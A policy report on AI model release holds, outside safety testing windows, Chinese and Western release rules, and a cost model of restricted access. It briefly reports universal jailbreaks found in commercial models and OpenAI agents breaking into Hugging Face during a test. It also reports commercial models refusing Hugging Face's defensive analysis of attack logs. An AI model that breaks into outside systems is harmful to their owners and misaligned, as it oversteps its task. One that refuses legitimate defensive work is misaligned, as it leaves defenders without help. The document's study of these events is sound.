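But outside testers choose what interests them. Most of the GLM-5.2 tests concerned hacking, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its tests about other capabilities. Probably few of the 857 releases in SemiAnalysis's count received nearly as much attention. A developer that relies on the public to test its models can expect much less help with a minor version than with a famous flagship.

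The main objection is that outsiders find problems too late. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered after release that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down but still circulates widely.

GLM-5.3 is a closer example, because Z.ai did delay its weights until late August. A month later, Anthropic's red team reported, in a passage that Willison quotes, that GLM-5.3 had crossed "a meaningful threshold" by succeeding at tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had always failed. On 29 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, and an attack needed only one click from the victim.

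Z.ai's partners may have seen these abilities during their two weeks with the model, in which case the delay gave them time to prepare, but Z.ai still released the weights. Otherwise, two weeks was too short to find them. Epoch's finding could help browser makers ship fixes faster, but Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model.

The developer of a closed model can still act on problems found after release. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can block those prompts for every user. Open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to test, but their developers can do the least about the results.

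Offering hosted access before releasing the weights helps with this problem only if people use the interval for testing. UK AISI planned its comparable tests of Kimi K3 for after Moonshot published the weights, although customers could already use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai offered a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the name Ox Alpha before confirming what it was and releasing the weights. That could have revealed faults while Z.ai was still able to withdraw the model, but most people trying it were probably looking for a useful product, not for dangerous behaviour.

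### Holding time and testing time

The 20 business days in the EU's code of practice are a useful yardstick for how long developers hold and test models. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations that miclchen also quotes, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially novel systems. The code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code's sentence about the 20 days does not specify who should do the testing, so a company might argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

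The table converts dates from earlier sections into working days. The middle column counts from the first outside access with a known date to the day before release. For GLM-5.3, it counts from the announcement to the day before the weights were published.

| Model | Working days before release | Working days a named tester used |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 7 | 5 (METR) |
| GPT-5 | 20 | about 15 (METR) |
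| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 11 | about 10 (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 6 (UK AISI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 3 (UK AISI) |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6 (SecureBio) |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 or 10 | not published |

No tester in the table reported using 20 working days, even for GPT-5, which had the longest interval. GPT-5.5 had the next longest, but SecureBio worked on it for only six days. UK AISI spent half as long testing Opus 4.6 as Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 had one more working day. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from a company known for speed, had about as long an interval as several closed models, but only its testers have no published results.

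Like the earlier minimum holds, the middle column leaves out any time before the developer invited a tester. Some testers never published their dates and may have spent longer on a model than the tester named in the table.

The longest holds are not evidence that waiting leads to more outside testing. The Alignment Research Center never received the final version of GPT-4, and chipmakers were the only outsiders reported to have had early access to DeepSeek's V4. GPT-2 and gpt-oss better support the case for waiting, because outside researchers tested both during their holds. The developer's plans for the time seem to matter more than the number of days.

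Extra days also help less if testers cannot use them fully. Some evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had begun holding back some of their strongest models that year. Cost also limits testing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder hacking benchmark would require buying information about unpublished flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

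To give testers 20 business days, a developer must either hand over an earlier checkpoint or hold the finished model about four weeks longer. It could avoid this choice by letting outsiders test several checkpoints during training and then briefly check the final one for changes.

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training for a different reason. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, because a misaligned model could already do damage in training or in internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test and no hold before public release would have prevented it. A company that tested throughout training could also release its models quickly without testing less, though Z.ai has not claimed to test this way.

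## What explains the differences

The known holds range from a few hours to 264 days. The table lists each one with the developer's country, whether it published the weights, the model's lag behind the best one on sale, and how good the model was at hacking. The lag is the time since a public model first scored as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For gpt-oss, it starts from the April 2025 release of the OpenAI models it roughly matched. A dash means there is no comparable result.

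| Model | Country | Weights | Known hold or delay | Behind the best public model | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | US | open | at least 264 days to the full weights | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | open | at most 137 days, probably nearer 13 | 34 days | – |
| Z.ai's usual practice in 2025 | China | open | a few hours, by its own account | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | open | at least 25 days to weights | about four months | failed every simulated network exercise without hints |
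| GPT-5 | US | closed | at least 28 days to hosted access | none | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | closed | 42 days of staff use before partners; never public | ahead of it | exploited unknown flaws without human help |
| GPT-5.5 | US | closed | at least 21 days to hosted access | none | large jump in UK AISI's tests |
| DeepSeek V4 preview | China | open | a version reportedly existed 55 days earlier | 260 days | level with a closed model five months older |
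| GLM-5.2 | China | open | 3 days from hosted access to weights | 210 days | level with a closed model four months older on short tasks |
| Kimi K3 | China | open | 11 days from hosted access to weights | 133 days | well below the newest closed models |
| Qwen3.8-Max | China | open | about 7 days from hosted access to weights | 150 days | – |
| GLM-5.3 | China | open | 11 or 14 days from announcement to weights | – | solved tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 always failed |
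| GPT-6 Astra | US | closed | 27 days from OpenAI's warning to first customers | none | "critical" in OpenAI's framework |
| Muse Spark Open | US | open | 43 to 190 days after the closed version | behind Meta's own best model | – |
| Qwen4-Max | China | closed | 5 days from limited preview to launch | – | attack material filtered from training |

Neither openness nor distance from the frontier reliably predicts how long a developer holds a finished model. OpenAI took 264 days to publish GPT-2 in full, while Z.ai described publishing within hours. Among the Chinese models, R1 was the closest to the frontier and probably had a short hold, but V4 trailed by the most and reportedly existed in some form for weeks before its preview.

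Country looks like a more promising explanation, because most of the Chinese figures are under two weeks and most of the American ones are over three. But the figures measure different intervals. The minimums for American closed models mostly start when an outside tester received the model. The Chinese figures for 2026 mostly start when customers or partners received it, so they leave out any time the developer kept the model to itself.

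Models' hacking ability is the explanation that best fits the deliberate delays of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai all slowed or restricted a release because of it, and they include American and Chinese companies and developers of closed and open models. GPT-5.5 is an exception, because it was also much better at hacking than earlier models, but OpenAI released it to ChatGPT subscribers after a documented minimum of only 21 days and delayed only the API, by one day.

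The table's fifteen rows are too few to prove much. Without GLM-5.3, the link between hacking ability and delay would rest entirely on closed American models. No Chinese model in the table led the market, and neither did any open-weight model after GPT-2, so it is impossible to separate the effect of leading from the effects of being closed or American. The reasons given for the delays also come from the developers themselves, who can benefit from telling customers that a model is too powerful to release at once.

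### Revenue from access and revenue from adoption

Commey describes a laboratory's choice of release policy r with a simple payoff:

U(r) = π(r) − χ × J(r)

Here π(r) is the laboratory's profit, J(r) is the harm the release does to everyone, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. If χ is small, the laboratory chooses mostly on profit. Closed access brings in subscriptions and usage data and makes customers dependent on the developer, whether or not it also gives the developer time for security work. Open release can win users quickly, undercut a competitor's product or set a technical standard, while other people bear the harm from misuse. A profit-seeking laboratory may therefore restrict a model too much or too little.

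Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open models after the success of R1 persuaded its leaders that openness could make the company famous and still bring in money through the API. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Zixuan Li said in the interview with ChinaTalk, as quoted by Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. He also said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to enter the American market.

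Alibaba has more to gain from selling access, because it owns a large cloud business. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks this is the most likely reason it offered the strongest Qwen3.6 model only through its API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a disagreement in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and managers, who cared more about API revenue. With Qwen3.8, Alibaba published the weights but also sought a share of revenue from other companies that host the model. It then kept its flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. TechNode reported a smaller open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, 18 days after the flagship's launch.

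These motives better explain whether a company publishes weights than how long it waits. A closed developer loses sales every day it holds a finished model, so revenue would push it to release quickly. Revenue gives a developer reason to delay only the weights, once it is selling hosted access. The delays of 3 to 11 days for GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 are too short to have earned their developers much extra. Meta's delay of at least 43 days for Muse Spark Open could have, though Meta may have spent part of that time on further training.

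### Computing power

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than their American competitors. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of American computing power, which put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang also cite a US government commission's estimate that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

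A company short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. Publishing the weights eases this, because other companies can run the model on their own machines. A shortage therefore gives a developer a reason to publish weights early, but it can also delay hosted access, as it reportedly did with DeepSeek's R2.

This explanation is weaker for the largest models. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips), so few organisations can use a downloaded copy and most people still depend on a hosted service. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing such weights changes little for China's security, partly because few people have the hardware to run them at a threatening scale.

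Chinese chips can also lengthen a hold. Liang reportedly said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and software written for Nvidia's chips needs further work to run well on Huawei's. Cheung and Wang argue that published weights let Chinese chipmakers do this work themselves. DeepSeek nevertheless gave them its V4 model weeks before release, which suggests that it wanted the model to run well on their chips from the first day.

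### Distillation and competition

A developer might hold a model back to stop competitors from training on its outputs. In July 2026, American officials accused Chinese companies of training on the outputs of leading American models and threatened sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that the United States was stigmatising Chinese companies on groundless pretexts.

None of the dated holds is clearly due to fear of distillation. Anthropic gave hacking as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview. A hold of a few weeks only postpones distillation, since competitors can start the day a model goes on sale, so this fear would be a better reason for never selling a model.

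Competition, by contrast, pushes developers to release sooner. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all announced or launched their flagships between 16 July and 14 August 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored within one point of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the ECI, so Kimi K3 would have looked much less impressive if it had launched a month later. American developers face the same pressure. GPT-5.5 removed most of Anthropic's lead within weeks.

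Competition helps explain why developers in either country rarely hold finished models for many months, but it doesn't explain why some wait weeks and others days. A laboratory with a large lead can wait longer, but even Anthropic's lead in April was small.

### Thresholds in safety policies

Developers' own safety policies directly affected only a few of these delays. OpenAI measured gpt-oss and Astra against the levels in its safety framework. But Anthropic's policy did not require the hold on Mythos Preview, Z.ai cited no numerical threshold for GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek released all of its models in the table before it published its policy.

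Thresholds can also shorten a hold. Once tests show that a model is below the threshold, the developer has a documented reason to release it and little reason to wait. Most models in the table were released after testing below a threshold or under no public threshold. DeepSeek's rules could make a larger difference because they apply separately to weights, though DeepSeek could loosen them if a competitor releases a stronger model.

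### Rules in China

Governments regulate several acts that people often call "release". The table lists the main rules and whether they apply to publishing weights or to a developer's internal use of a model.

| Rule | Status | Publishing weights | Internal use | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | in force | covers public services, not the file itself | outside their scope | depends on the assessment and filing |
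| China's export registration | in force since 16 October 2026 | yes, for listed technologies | only if the technology leaves China | registration before export |
| China's draft export catalogue | not final in mid-November 2026 | licence, mostly automatic; ban for some attack tools | only if the technology leaves China | time to obtain a licence |
| California's SB 53 | in force | yes, for very large models | summaries of risk assessments | none |
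| EU AI Act and code of practice | in force; the code is voluntary | yes, for models with systemic risk | reach is less clear | none fixed |
| US government requests and orders | case by case | no general power over published weights | the June order covered foreign staff | set each time |

China's 2023 measures cover companies that offer generative AI to the public, and Commey notes that research and internal applications are outside their stated scope. Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which set up the filing system, give regulators 30 working days to process a complete application. The assessment is harder to time because developers don't usually announce when they apply or when officials finish.

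These duties are unlikely to explain the delays in releasing weights. They govern the relationship between a service and its users, so they matter more for hosted access in China than for weights posted on Hugging Face. Z.ai also released models within hours of finishing them, so it must have either completed the approvals for its service earlier or not needed a new assessment for each version.

China's export rules cover model weights. On 16 October 2026, the country's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 restrictions in the proposal. The bans would cover AI that generates and alters malicious code for attacks on sensitive systems, such as critical infrastructure and defence. Tools that help find vulnerabilities, which are useful to both attackers and defenders,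 would need a licence.

"World-leading" models would also need a licence, but the draft does not ban their export. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the restriction covers weights, important checkpoints and other core technology if a model meets any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10^26 calculations to train;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
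- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or number of uses.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) links the size test to models trained on "important data", but Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat such data as a separate reason for control. By 20 October no released Chinese model had met the first test, and ChinaTalk counted four above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. The ranking test is much looser, because a weak but popular model could qualify on its number of uses alone.

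Export licences can take time. *China to curb some AI tech exports* (Taipei Times, 2020) reports that, under the catalogue as revised that year, a company needed a letter of intent from the authorities before it could negotiate an export of restricted technology, and a final permit before any transfer. A Chinese trade expert quoted in the article said the rules also covered transfers abroad within one company. The new controls could therefore apply if a developer sent weights to its own foreign office for internal use.

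The ministries have promised to make exporting open models easier. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that open-source exports would get automatic licences and could go ahead on registration, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Selling API access abroad would not count as exporting the model. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to rush to release large models before the rules become final, which would shorten holds until then.

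The registration requirement took effect immediately. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* repeats a claim from a state broadcaster's account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. The broadcaster has an interest in showing that the system works, but if the claim is right, registration added less than a week for these two companies.

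That makes the draft a weak explanation for Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed a month after the announcement. The rules did favour hosted access, because the model was large enough to be covered but its API was not. But Alibaba could presumably have registered as DeepSeek did, and it had kept earlier Max models closed without such a rule. The proposed ban on attack tools better explains why Alibaba and others reduced their models' offensive skills, and Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg also draw this connection. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, classification depends on a system's functions and intended use, not its name, so it remains unclear when a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills would count as a banned tool.

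Informal pressure came earlier. According to a Reuters report of 7 July that Cheung and Wang cite, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Z.ai announced its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The meeting may have encouraged the delay, though Z.ai gave only the model's abilities as the reason.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. The October draft, which followed a summer of strong Chinese models, fits the first half of that pattern. The automatic licences fit the pattern less well, and the paper also warns that a weak economy would push policy towards looser control.

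### Rules in the United States and Europe

California's SB 53 uses the same training threshold as the Chinese draft, 10^26 calculations. Besides the summaries on internal use, it requires developers above that threshold to publish a report on what they did before release, no later than the day a new model comes out. It sets no minimum time for testing. The law mainly affects American developers, since no released Chinese model had reached the threshold by October 2026.

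The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a lower level, 10^25 calculations. The largest Chinese models have used about twice that, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by ChinaTalk. Publishing the weights exempts a developer from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from the duties for models with systemic risk, which include evaluating the model and reducing its risks. The code's 20 business days for evaluators are the closest thing in any of these rules to a minimum testing period.

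The US government has caused the clearest delays through its request over GPT-5.6 and its order on Fable 5, both closed models, without relying on a permanent rule about release. Cheung and Wang point out that it has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The Biden administration's framework of January 2025 would have required licences for exporting the weights of advanced closed models but not of published ones, and the Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. American chip controls may slow the training of Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

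### How one developer's speed changes the value of another's hold

Commey's model shows how much a hold is worth when skilled attackers and ordinary defenders can find substitutes, each group at its own rate λ per year. A group's expected time with the capability under restriction, counting later years for less, is:

A = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

The discount rate ρ determines how quickly later years lose value. If the laboratory published the model at once, attackers and defenders would both have it from the start, and neither would gain an advantage. Under restriction, A is larger for the group with the higher λ. Restriction therefore favors attackers over defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster.

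Commey assumes, for illustration, that attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. At those rates, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders have a substitute within a year. With future access discounted at 0.35 a year, attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90.

The rate λ is the sum of the rates for separate routes, such as theft, distillation and another company's release, so a fast open-weight developer can raise λ for a slow closed developer's model. Suppose open releases add 1.0 to the rate for both groups, equivalent to one new substitute a year on average. Within a year, 86% of attackers and 82% of defenders would have a substitute. A one-year hold would then keep the model from only 14% of attackers, compared with 39% without the open releases. It would also shut out fewer defenders, so both the benefit and the harm of holding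 the model would shrink.

The effect on a defender-first window depends on its length. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before an attacker finds a substitute and before the model becomes public:

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Here λ is the attackers' rate, τ is the length of the window in years and μ is the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection. His baseline μ is 2.5, so defenders need almost five months on average. The table shows the result for the two weeks that Z.ai promised for GLM-5.3, the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and a full year.

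| Window | Attackers' rate 0.95 | Attackers' rate 1.95, with faster open releases |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 9% |
| 63 days | 33% | 30% |
| one year | 70% | 56% |

In this model, faster competitors barely reduce the benefit of windows as short as those developers have used. A two-week window is limited mainly because defenders cannot install protection in time. Faster competitors reduce the benefit of a long window much more, because attackers have more time to find an alternative.

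However, open models don't come out at a steady rate, and everyone with the hardware can get a new one on the same day. Commey acknowledges that his model leaves out such common shocks. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about 140 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is only a partial substitute, so withholding Mythos Preview probably still gave some protection. If GLM-5.3 were as good at hacking, that protection would have ended the day Z.ai published it, however slowly attackers had been finding substitutes before.

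Commey also compared whole release policies by trying 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping a model under controlled access was best in 25% of combinations assuming attackers found substitutes most slowly, and in 13% assuming they found them fastest. Controlled access was best in 32% of all combinations when he widened the range of assumptions, and in 8% when he narrowed it. These percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities.

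A fast open release can also help defenders when closed models refuse their requests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, about a month after Z.ai published the model's weights.

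Chinese officials may in turn rely on American laboratories being ahead. Webster suggests that they expect those laboratories to run into new dangers first, which would give officials time to block a risky open release at home. But if an American company kept a model to itself and did not disclose its dangers, Chinese regulators would get no warning, while Chinese developers continued to close the gap.
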